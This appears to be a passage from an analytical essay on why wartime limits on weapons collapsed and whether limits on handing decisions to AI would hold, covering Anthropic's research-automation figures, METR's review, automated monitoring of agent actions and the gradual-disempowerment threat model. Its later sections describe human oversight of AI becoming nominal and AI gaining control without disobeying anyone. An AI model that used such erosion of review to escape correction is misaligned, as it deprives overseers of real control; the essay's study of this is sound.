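The American strategist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on a limit without negotiating if it stands out from the other possible limits. He called such a limit a focal point. In the passages that Scharre and Lamberth quote, he considers how the two sides in the Second World War might have limited gas without banning it, by allowing it only against soldiers, only for defending forces, or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have made sense, but neither side could have guessed which one the other had in mind. "No gas" was the only rule simple enough for both to agree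 on without discussion.

The clarity of the threshold explains why the limit on gas survived isolated incidents better than the limit on bombing did, but it doesn't explain the balloon and landmine cases well. The balloon ban set a clear threshold by prohibiting dropping explosives from the air, yet most great powers refused to renew it. The landmine treaty is nearly as clear, although Scharre and Lamberth point out that its definitions contain complicated exceptions. The five governments that left the treaty did not complain about those definitions; they left because they wanted the mines.

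Scharre and Lamberth suggest that limits on submarines and aircraft might have lasted if governments had banned the weapons completely instead of regulating their use. But governments could have banned submarines in 1899 and again in 1921–1922, and they refused because many of them wanted the weapon. So when a simple ban lasts, people may overestimate how much its simplicity helped.

### Legro's three measures and military culture

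Legro, whose work compares submarines, bombing and gas in the Second World War, asked whether stronger norms produced more restraint. He measured a norm's strength in three ways:

- **Specificity** is how clearly the rule defines what it allows and forbids.
- **Durability** is how long the rule has existed and how well it has survived challenges.
- **Concordance** is how widely governments accept the rule in treaties and diplomacy.

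By these measures, the submarine rule should have been the hardest to break. It set out what a captain had to do, it came from long-standing custom, and 48 states had accepted the 1936 protocol by January 1939. The gas ban was simple, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and armies had used gas heavily in the previous war. The limit on bombing cities was weaker on every measure, because governments had never turned the draft air rules into a treaty.

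Stronger rules did not always last longer. Germany began removing the limits on submarine warfare within weeks of entering the war, and the United States abandoned them within hours. Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities for about eight months under a much weaker rule, and the limit on gas lasted longest. A specific rule can also be complicated. The submarine protocol described a captain's duties in detail, but both sides could still argue about whether an armed merchant ship that reported U-boats by radio counted as a merchant ship.

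Legro's measures also describe a norm as a whole, so they cannot explain why states subject to the same norm behaved differently. The landmine ban was equally specific and old for Norway and Poland, but only Poland left. Japan used gas against China but, under the same ban, did not use it as a regular weapon against American forces.

Legro found that military culture, meaning an armed service's established beliefs about how it should fight, better explained why limits broke in the Second World War. A service that believes in a method plans for it and asks to use it.

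British bombing is one example. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force for most of the 1920s, claimed that bombing had twenty times as much effect on morale as on material, apparently without evidence, according to Scharre and Lamberth. Britain then built its air force around long-range bombers, while Germany's concentrated on supporting troops. When the British army was driven out of France, Britain had a strong reason to use its bombers.

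Culture explains less well why the German air force bombed British cities for eight months from September 1940. It explains Germany's use of gas in 1915 even less well, because the German army had no tradition of gas warfare and many of its officers disliked the weapon. Legro's finding concerns the Second World War, however, so the 1915 case is evidence only against extending that finding to other wars. The American submarine campaign partly fits the cultural explanation, since the navy's planners wanted such a campaign but its crews had trained under the old rule.

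### Military value and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth combine many of these ideas, arguing that a limit succeeds when it is both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how useful governments think a weapon is, compared with how horrible or destabilising they think it is. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armies can follow it, whether they can see others following it, and how many countries have to cooperate.

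Scharre and Lamberth build on two earlier lists, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, who both treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important factor. They illustrate this by comparing nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, but governments have kept them because of their unique military value, while most governments have been willing to give up chemical weapons.

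The framework fits the balloon, submarine and bombing cases well, but it has so many factors that it can explain almost any result after the event. For example, usefulness explains why a limit on a useful weapon breaks, but clarity or fear of retaliation can explain why such a limit holds.

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint in using gas in 1939–1945 mainly to its doubtful military value, but elsewhere they say gas remained valuable because it forced enemy troops to fight in masks, which made it hard for them to see, breathe and shoot accurately. Both claims can be true, since a weapon can be useful without being decisive. But if gas was still useful, its low military value can explain the restraint only in combination with fear of retaliation.

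The landmine withdrawals are the hardest case for Scharre and Lamberth's framework. In 2022 they classed the treaty as generally successful and gave its clarity as one reason. When five members began to leave three years later, their governments' fear of Russia had grown, while the mines' usefulness and the treaty's clarity had changed little. Scharre and Lamberth do say that political conditions can change how desirable a limit is, but their framework does not predict when this will happen or which members will leave first.

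### Morrow's data on reciprocity

The political scientist James Morrow tested the role of reciprocity on many more wars. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, an early version of a later book, rated how well each side in twentieth-century wars followed the rules on issues such as prisoners, civilians, bombing and gas. He had ratings for 947 cases:

| Level of compliance | Cases | Share |
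|---|---|---|
| Full | 385 | 41% |
| High | 306 | 32% |
| Low | 195 | 21% |
| None | 61 | 6% |

States followed the rules fully or to a high degree in almost three-quarters of cases. Famous collapses are therefore a poor guide to how often limits fail. However, a small war can count as much in these totals as the war between Britain and Germany, and some states complied only because they had no aircraft or gas to use.

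Morrow also compared the two sides in each war. In a table of 1,066 cases, which counts every pair of enemies once in each direction, the two sides had the same rating 54 per cent of the time and were within one level of each other 93 per cent of the time. Ratings would often be that close by chance, because there were only four levels and most ratings were near the top. If the two sides' conduct were unrelated, with each level as common as it was in the 947 cases, about 32 per cent of pairs would still match and 74 per cent would be within one level. The actual figures are clearly higher, which is evidence of reciprocity, but weaker evidence than the 93 per cent alone suggests.

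Two enemies may also behave alike because they are fighting the same bitter war, rather than because each is responding to the other. Morrow tried to separate these effects statistically and reports that the pattern remained.

In Morrow's data, the rules on chemical and biological weapons have the best compliance record and those on the treatment of civilians have the worst. He attributes much of the difference to how easily individuals can break a rule without orders. Any soldier can shoot a prisoner, but he can use gas only if his commanders supply it. Frequent individual crimes make it hard for an enemy to know whether a government has abandoned a limit.

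This explains the contrast between gas and bombing well, but it explains submarine warfare poorly. Morrow expects better conduct at sea because officers, not ordinary sailors, decide whether to attack, and his data support this for the century as a whole. But in both world wars, the limit on submarines collapsed because governments or naval commands ordered captains to ignore it.

Researchers also disagree about whether treaties matter. Scharre and Lamberth think a limit's legal status has little or no effect on its success. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) found that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies that ratified were more likely to comply, but ratification made no difference to other states' compliance. His chapter *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (2014) explains that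 ratification leads both sides to expect restraint, and the threat of retaliation then enforces that expectation.

The main cases here fit Scharre and Lamberth's view better, since the widely accepted submarine rule failed, while the United States and Japan did not use gas against each other even though neither had ratified the ban. But two cases can't overturn a statistical average. Stronger reciprocity also does not always mean more restraint, because it makes each side more likely to break a rule once the other has.

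In the American submarine decision, the landmine withdrawals and Anthropic's change of policy, the people in charge acted on what they expected a rival to do or what they expected to gain, and retaliation played almost no part.

Reciprocity can also mean more than retaliation. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that soldiers treat prisoners humanely partly because they want others to see them as lawful and deserving of the same treatment. That fits the American air commanders who privately worried about how history would judge them, although their worries did not stop them from burning Tokyo.

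### Desperation

Another explanation is that governments break limits when they are desperate. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, an article by Alexander Downes, identifies two conditions that lead governments to target civilians. They may want to win a long war of attrition and save their own soldiers' lives, or they may intend to conquer and annex the enemy's land. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, a book that develops this argument, Downes found that democracies were especially likely to target civilians when desperate, whereas quick victories allowed them to hold back.

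Germany in 1917 and Britain after the fall of France fit the first condition. The bombing of Tokyo fits it less obviously, because the United States was winning, but American commanders wanted to avoid the casualties of an invasion. The bombing of Warsaw fits the second condition, since Germany annexed much of Poland.

The main evidence against the theory that desperation breaks limits is the limited use of gas in the Second World War. Britain was desperate in 1940, and Germany and Japan were in 1945, but Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other and Japan did not use it against the Americans. The theory also does not fit the American order for unrestricted submarine warfare, which came on the country's first day in the war, or the withdrawals from the landmine treaty, which came in peacetime.

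Submarine warfare also shows how hard it is to define a civilian, since a merchant sailor could have a gun on deck and orders to ram submarines. *Victims of War*, the Wilson Quarterly's review of Downes's book, objects that he treats "civilian" and "noncombatant" as the same, although some civilians fight and some soldiers, such as doctors, do not. The review also points out that nobody knows how many civilians died in many of these wars, which makes the theory harder to test.

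Morrow disagrees with the desperation view about when governments break the rules. He argues that a government has reason to break a rule early if doing so brings a military advantage. If the first violation comes late, he expects it from the winning side, which can use it to force a quick surrender and has less to fear from retaliation. The summary of his finished book, *Order within anarchy*, reports that violations occur early in wars.

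The cases support both arguments, partly because the arguments address different questions. In February 1915, six months into the war, Germany first declared that it would sink merchant ships without warning, which fits Morrow's argument. It later restored the rules, then decided in January 1917 to abandon them again, which fits Downes's. Britain also began raiding Germany well before it ordered attacks on the population's morale. A theory about first violations may therefore be little help in predicting when a norm collapses.

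### Recurring conditions and isolated ones

The most consistent condition was expected gain or fear of a rival. Scharre and Lamberth describe two older cases that fit this pattern. In 1523 Henry VIII of England banned anyone with an income below £100 a year from owning a gun, but he lifted the restriction in 1543 when he went to war with France. Japan's rulers kept gun production very low for about 250 years, during which they faced no serious foreign threat and only one brief rebellion. Governments imposed these limits on their own people, so they are only a loose comparison, but both limits applied to guns and the two countries faced very different levels of danger.

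In some cases, mainly submarines, bombing and Anthropic, following the rules also put a party at a disadvantage, and the thresholds were open to dispute. Even more often, no outside power could punish violations. But that was also true when the limit on gas held, so it cannot explain why the other limits broke and that one did not.

Each of the other conditions was decisive in at most one case. The balloon ban was the only limit that ended because its term ran out. A mistaken attack helped to start a much larger campaign only in the bombing of cities, and Germany would probably have bombed London soon anyway. The submarine war of 1915–1917 was the only case in which an outside power restored a limit by threatening punishment and then carried out the threat when the limit broke again. The American submarine decision is the only case in which officers may have abandoned a limit without their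 political leaders' knowledge.

Eight cases cannot show which conditions cause a limit to break. Even if each condition were either present or absent, eight conditions could combine in 256 ways. Only one limit in the table held, the one on gas in 1939–1945. If a condition were present in seven of the eight cases for reasons unrelated to the outcome, there would still be a one in eight chance that the gas case was the one without it. With eight conditions to check, such a coincidence would not be surprising.

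Earlier cases also influenced later ones. Germany's conduct in 1917 shaped what navies expected in 1939, and memories of gas in the First World War shaped decisions about it in the Second. Anyone filling in the table knows how each case ended, and may rate the expected gain from gas as doubtful partly because the main belligerents did not use it in the Second World War.

The cases are more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for confirming one. The landmine withdrawals show that a limit can fail without an accident, and the balloon ban shows that a clear threshold is not enough to preserve a limit.

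To test how much expected gain matters, a historian would need cases in which a government was confident that breaking a limit would bring a large advantage and still held back. No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, which may be such a case, but it is hard to tell how much of that restraint comes from the norm against using them and how much from fear of retaliation.

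## How far the same conditions apply to handing authority to AI

Most decisions that an organisation could hand to AI do not involve weapons. Companies decide whom to hire, where to invest and which suppliers to use. Public offices decide who receives a benefit and whose tax return to examine. AI companies decide which experiments to run and when a model is ready for release. An organisation hands over authority if it lets an AI system make such decisions, or if the person who approves the system's decisions has no real opportunity to refuse.

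Few decisions about handing authority to AI have an old, widely accepted limit whose collapse historians could study, so the conditions under which other limits broke can only help predict whether a new one would last.

### Delegation in AI research

AI research offers the best figures, because Anthropic has begun to publish how much of its own research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. The table follows the account in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

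| Level | What the AI does | Share of the work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

In February Claude had led less than 1 per cent of the work.

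Anthropic's own models made these ratings. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude studied how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated them. If that model consistently overrated Claude's part, the 26 per cent figure is too high, but a constant bias would be less likely to produce the steep rise since February.

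METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff, and also found that AI was speeding up the work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimate of 1.9 is highly sensitive to the method. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models.

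METR also found that human researchers were still in control. Anthropic has handed much of the work of research to AI, but this evidence suggests it has handed over far less of the authority to decide what the research is for.

### The argument that competition forces delegation

Suppose two insurance companies employ people to review every claim, and each earns 10. If one lets an AI system decide claims alone, it can cut its prices and earn 12, while the other falls to 5. If both do so, they lose the savings to price competition, pay for more mistakes and earn 7 each. Both earn more if they both keep their reviewers than if they both drop them, but each earns more by dropping its own, whatever the other does.

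In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect this kind of pressure across the economy, culture and government. They argue that companies with strict human oversight would probably lose to rivals that give AI substantial control. AI could gain this control without seizing power or disobeying anyone.

Their larger argument is about why institutions serve people at all:

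1. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives people influence even where they have no vote.
2. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies and governments need people less.
3. People then lose some of the means by which they could object, such as going on strike or refusing to buy.
4. Companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence the governments that might have restrained them. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

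Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become permanent and even lead to human extinction. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

The early steps have more evidence behind them than the later ones. In November 2026 Anthropic published interviews with 58 of its customers. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, a Japanese report on the study, says that about two-thirds of the companies had cut hiring because of AI, though ten had hired more, and only two had seen employees lose their jobs to automation. Five had dismissed employees who refused to adopt AI, so those companies, at least, gave little weight to an employee's preference for working without it. But businesses that buy Claude are not a representative sample, and using AI is very different from letting it run the company.

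Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with each change reinforcing the next. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight over it, possibly well before the technology arrives. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

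The events of 2026 support Jedlička's point that people react, since even the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. But such reactions may not last. An employee revolt led Google to give up military drone work in 2018, but the company dropped the resulting pledge seven years later. Kulveit and colleagues also foresaw the objection that people will react, and reply that coordination is hard because the institutions people would use to resist are under the same pressure.

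Another dispute is whether AI systems that do what people want would solve the problem. Kulveit and colleagues think they would not, because competition could leave everyone worse off even if each system served its owner faithfully. A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* disagreed, pointing to corrigibility, which means that an AI system accepts correction from people. Corrigible systems would make mistakes easier to reverse, but they would not give either insurer in the example a reason to be the first to bring back its reviewers.

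### Gain, preparation and punishment

A large expected gain or fear of a rival was at least partly present every time a limit broke, and this condition is clearly present in AI research. In informal polls, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express, though the company's overall progress had sped up by much less. But a limit can break even if the expected gain never arrives, as Holtzendorff's forecast of 1917 shows.

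AI companies are also well prepared to delegate more. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) running at any one time on its main internal platform. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that by then, agents directed by employees were working six times as many hours as the employees.

People affected by AI decisions usually cannot retaliate in kind. Someone rejected for a job or a benefit by a program may be able to appeal, sue or complain to a politician, but cannot threaten retaliation as one government armed with gas could threaten another. Limits on AI are also easy to abandon, because a company can rewrite its own policy and a government can often change how its offices work without consulting any other country.

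In one respect, companies are better placed than the navies and air forces were. A government can order every insurer to keep its reviewers, so that none loses business by obeying. No authority could bind both Britain and Germany in this way. But a government has to be willing to use this power. In September 2026, President Trump called fears about AI's risks "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A national law would also not cover competitors abroad.

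### Can people approve decisions at machine speed?

In August 2026, Anthropic's software analysed more than a billion decisions by AI agents. Spending ten seconds on each decision would take people about 2.8 million hours, or a month's work for more than 17,000 full-time employees.

Anthropic therefore has software screen every action before the agent carries it out. In August, the software blocked about one action in 47,000. A separate program checks transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. People still design this process and handle the worst cases, but they do not approve the agents' work in any ordinary sense.

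Requiring human approval costs an AI system much of its speed, much as the prize rules deprived a submarine of its protective concealment by making it surface. Agents at Anthropic spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today, so an agent that never had to wait could finish the same session in a fifth of the time. Some of that waiting is for new instructions rather than approval, and some is probably because the employee is busy elsewhere. Even so, the delay creates a strong temptation to ask people less often.

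The prize rules applied to every merchant ship, but a company does not need the same rule for every decision. Many of the agents' billion decisions are presumably as minor as opening a file. A company could let software make those and have a person decide whether to dismiss an employee or release a new model. If AI cuts three weeks of preparation to an hour, a manager who then takes a day to decide loses very little of the time saved.

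This works less well when many small decisions add up to a large one. Thousands of changes to a program may each look harmless but together alter how it behaves. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the company's code. Anthropic can hire reviewers, slow down or review less carefully, and competition makes less careful review more attractive.

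People can also keep formally approving decisions after their approval has stopped being a real check, as Israeli officers described in their account of the 20-second target checks in Gaza. A benefits office could end up doing this without anyone planning it, and could still truthfully say that a person approves every decision. Suppose an official who once decided 20 claims a day now has to review 240 recommendations from an AI system in eight hours, which gives her two minutes for each. If she rejects one, she may have to justify it to her manager, but nobody asks why she accepted the others.

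In NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, an engineer at Anthropic described the strain as "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". A rule that only requires a signature would not show an organisation whether its reviewers still had control. The organisation could test this by slipping known errors into the work they review and counting how many they caught.

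### Thresholds and what rivals can see

Outside weapons, no limit on delegation is yet as clear as "no gas". "A person must decide" is less clear because even the official with 240 claims satisfies it. Anthropic's scale has a fairly clear top level, at which no person takes part. Anthropic's work is now crossing the boundary below that, between AI that does large parts of a task under close direction and AI that does most of it under supervision, and this difference is a matter of degree.

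Thresholds based on the speed of research are no easier to apply. If a rule required a company to stop once AI progress had doubled in pace, honest analysts could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached that point, because METR's range is 1.1 to 2.9. A similar disagreement has already arisen over a threshold meant to give early warning of danger from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' later assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have passed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration", as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

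Rivals can see very little of how much authority the others hand to AI. An army knows when it has been bombed or gassed, but a company that stops reviewing its AI agents' work does so in private. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Their products are not much easier to judge. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 leading agents and found that their developers differed in how much they disclosed.

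The repeated-game model shows why this matters. It assumed that each side notices at once when the other breaks the limit. Suppose instead that noticing takes k months, so the side that breaks the limit enjoys the high payoff T for k months before both fall back to P. Restraint then holds only if

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. A company that values next month's profits at 90 per cent of this month's has a d of 0.9. If its rivals would notice a breach within six months, dᵏ is at least 0.53 and the company keeps to the limit. If they would need seven months, dᵏ falls to 0.48 and it breaks the limit, even though its patience and profits are the same.

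Outside inspection could shorten the delay, but it faces a problem that Scharre and Lamberth identify in arms control. The openness that reassures a rival may also expose a country's weaknesses. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, explained in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the evidence "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster."

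That is a good reason, though it also protects the company's business. The arrangement lets an inspector publish a conclusion without revealing the evidence behind it, which helps only if rivals trust the inspector. Anthropic plans to go further by giving outside evaluators access comparable to its own employees'. If several competitors did the same, each would have some way to learn that another had abandoned a shared limit.

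### How AI differs from the weapons

A company that gives an unreliable AI system too much authority may be the first to be harmed, because the system could delete its records, lose its money or approve fraudulent claims. British soldiers at Loos were similarly harmed when their own gas blew back into their trenches. This risk gives organisations a selfish reason to limit AI's authority, even if they don't trust others to do the same. Competition may strengthen that reason for now, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the best models have become so similar that developers increasingly have to compete on cost and reliability.

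This protection will weaken as AI improves, just as armies worried less about the wind once they learned to fire gas in shells. The protection also covers only harm to the user. A bank whose system wrongly refuses loans to creditworthy customers loses a little profit on each, but the customers may lose their homes.

Companies also gain from delegating to AI in peacetime. Governments at peace could keep their promises about gas or submarines for years while giving up almost nothing, but a company pays for its human reviewers every month. That expense lasts as long as the company keeps the reviewers, whereas the wartime pressure to break a limit ends with the war. On the other hand, companies rarely face a moment like January 1917, when German leaders thought they would be ruined unless they broke the limits on submarine warfare by a certain date. Most firms can try a system on a few decisions,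 see what goes wrong and withdraw it.

AI research may be an exception. If a company's models help it build better ones at twice its rival's pace, it gains a year of progress on that rival every year. Its rivals may then feel that delegating will help only if they do it soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

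Few companies build the strongest AI systems. Stanford HAI placed six in the top tier in March 2026: Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI from the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek from China. Scharre and Lamberth argue that limits are easier to achieve when fewer parties have to agree, and six companies under two governments is far fewer than the 48 states that had accepted the submarine protocol by 1939. But having few companies helps mainly with limits on building and selling AI. A vast number of customers make the decisions about hiring, loans and benefits, and they can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best of these trailed the best closed model by only 3.3 per cent.

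Taking authority back from AI may be harder than giving up a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people will stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which will make automation more necessary. NDTV reports that the junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires has fallen from 27 per cent to 9 per cent since early 2025. The company tripled in size within a year and its technical hiring grew, so it has not stopped training people. But an industry that hires few beginners will eventually have few experts who can tell whether an AI system is right.

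Loss of skill may have helped restrain the use of gas, because armies that had stopped practising with it found it harder to use. Handing decisions to AI, however, weakens the skill people would need to take those decisions back. Organisations can act to limit this loss. HeadTopics describes a law firm whose junior lawyers were losing practice because AI wrote first drafts, so the firm paired them with senior lawyers to correct the drafts together.

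### Narrow limits and the case of nuclear launch

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear down human influence across whole societies. Scharre and Lamberth think governments probably can't ban all military uses of AI but may be able to restrict particular ones. These positions are compatible, because a few narrow limits could hold while people lose influence over most other decisions. The main disagreement is then about how much those limits would protect.

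The promise to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands is one of the most promising candidates.

| Condition | Human-only nuclear launch |
|---|---|
| High expected gain or fear of a rival | Usually low, but higher for a government that fears an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond |
| A rule the technology cannot follow | No. A person can give the order, though perhaps with only minutes to think |
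| A limit of degree | No for the launch order, yes for the warnings and advice behind it |
| Accidents or disputed first breaches | A false alarm is possible, and nobody outside may notice that a government has automated its system |
| Victims unable to retaliate | No, between nuclear powers |
| Organisations already prepared | Unclear, because the systems are secret |
| An exit clause | None needed, since the promises are political statements |
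| No outside power able to punish | Yes |

For nuclear launch decisions, three of the conditions that favour collapse are weak or absent: the gain from automation is usually small, people can comply, and the launch order is a clear threshold. The absence of inspections also matters less than it would elsewhere. Governments held back from using gas partly because the other side might retaliate in kind. A government that automates its own nuclear launch decision risks a software error starting a war that destroys it, so it would have reason to keep a person in charge even if it discovered that its enemy had not.

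This reason could fail in a crisis. A government that expected an attack to kill its leaders within minutes might want a machine that could respond after they were dead, and its fear of a rival would then be as strong as in any of the historical cases. The rule could also fail earlier, because a president with five minutes to judge a warning from software may have little more control than the official with two minutes for each claim.

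A government also gives up very little by keeping this promise in normal times. Like the treaty against bullets that leave glass in the body, the promise may last mainly because nobody wants what it forbids. An insurer that keeps its reviewers while a rival undercuts its prices gives up money every month, and the nuclear promise is almost no evidence that the insurer would continue to keep them.
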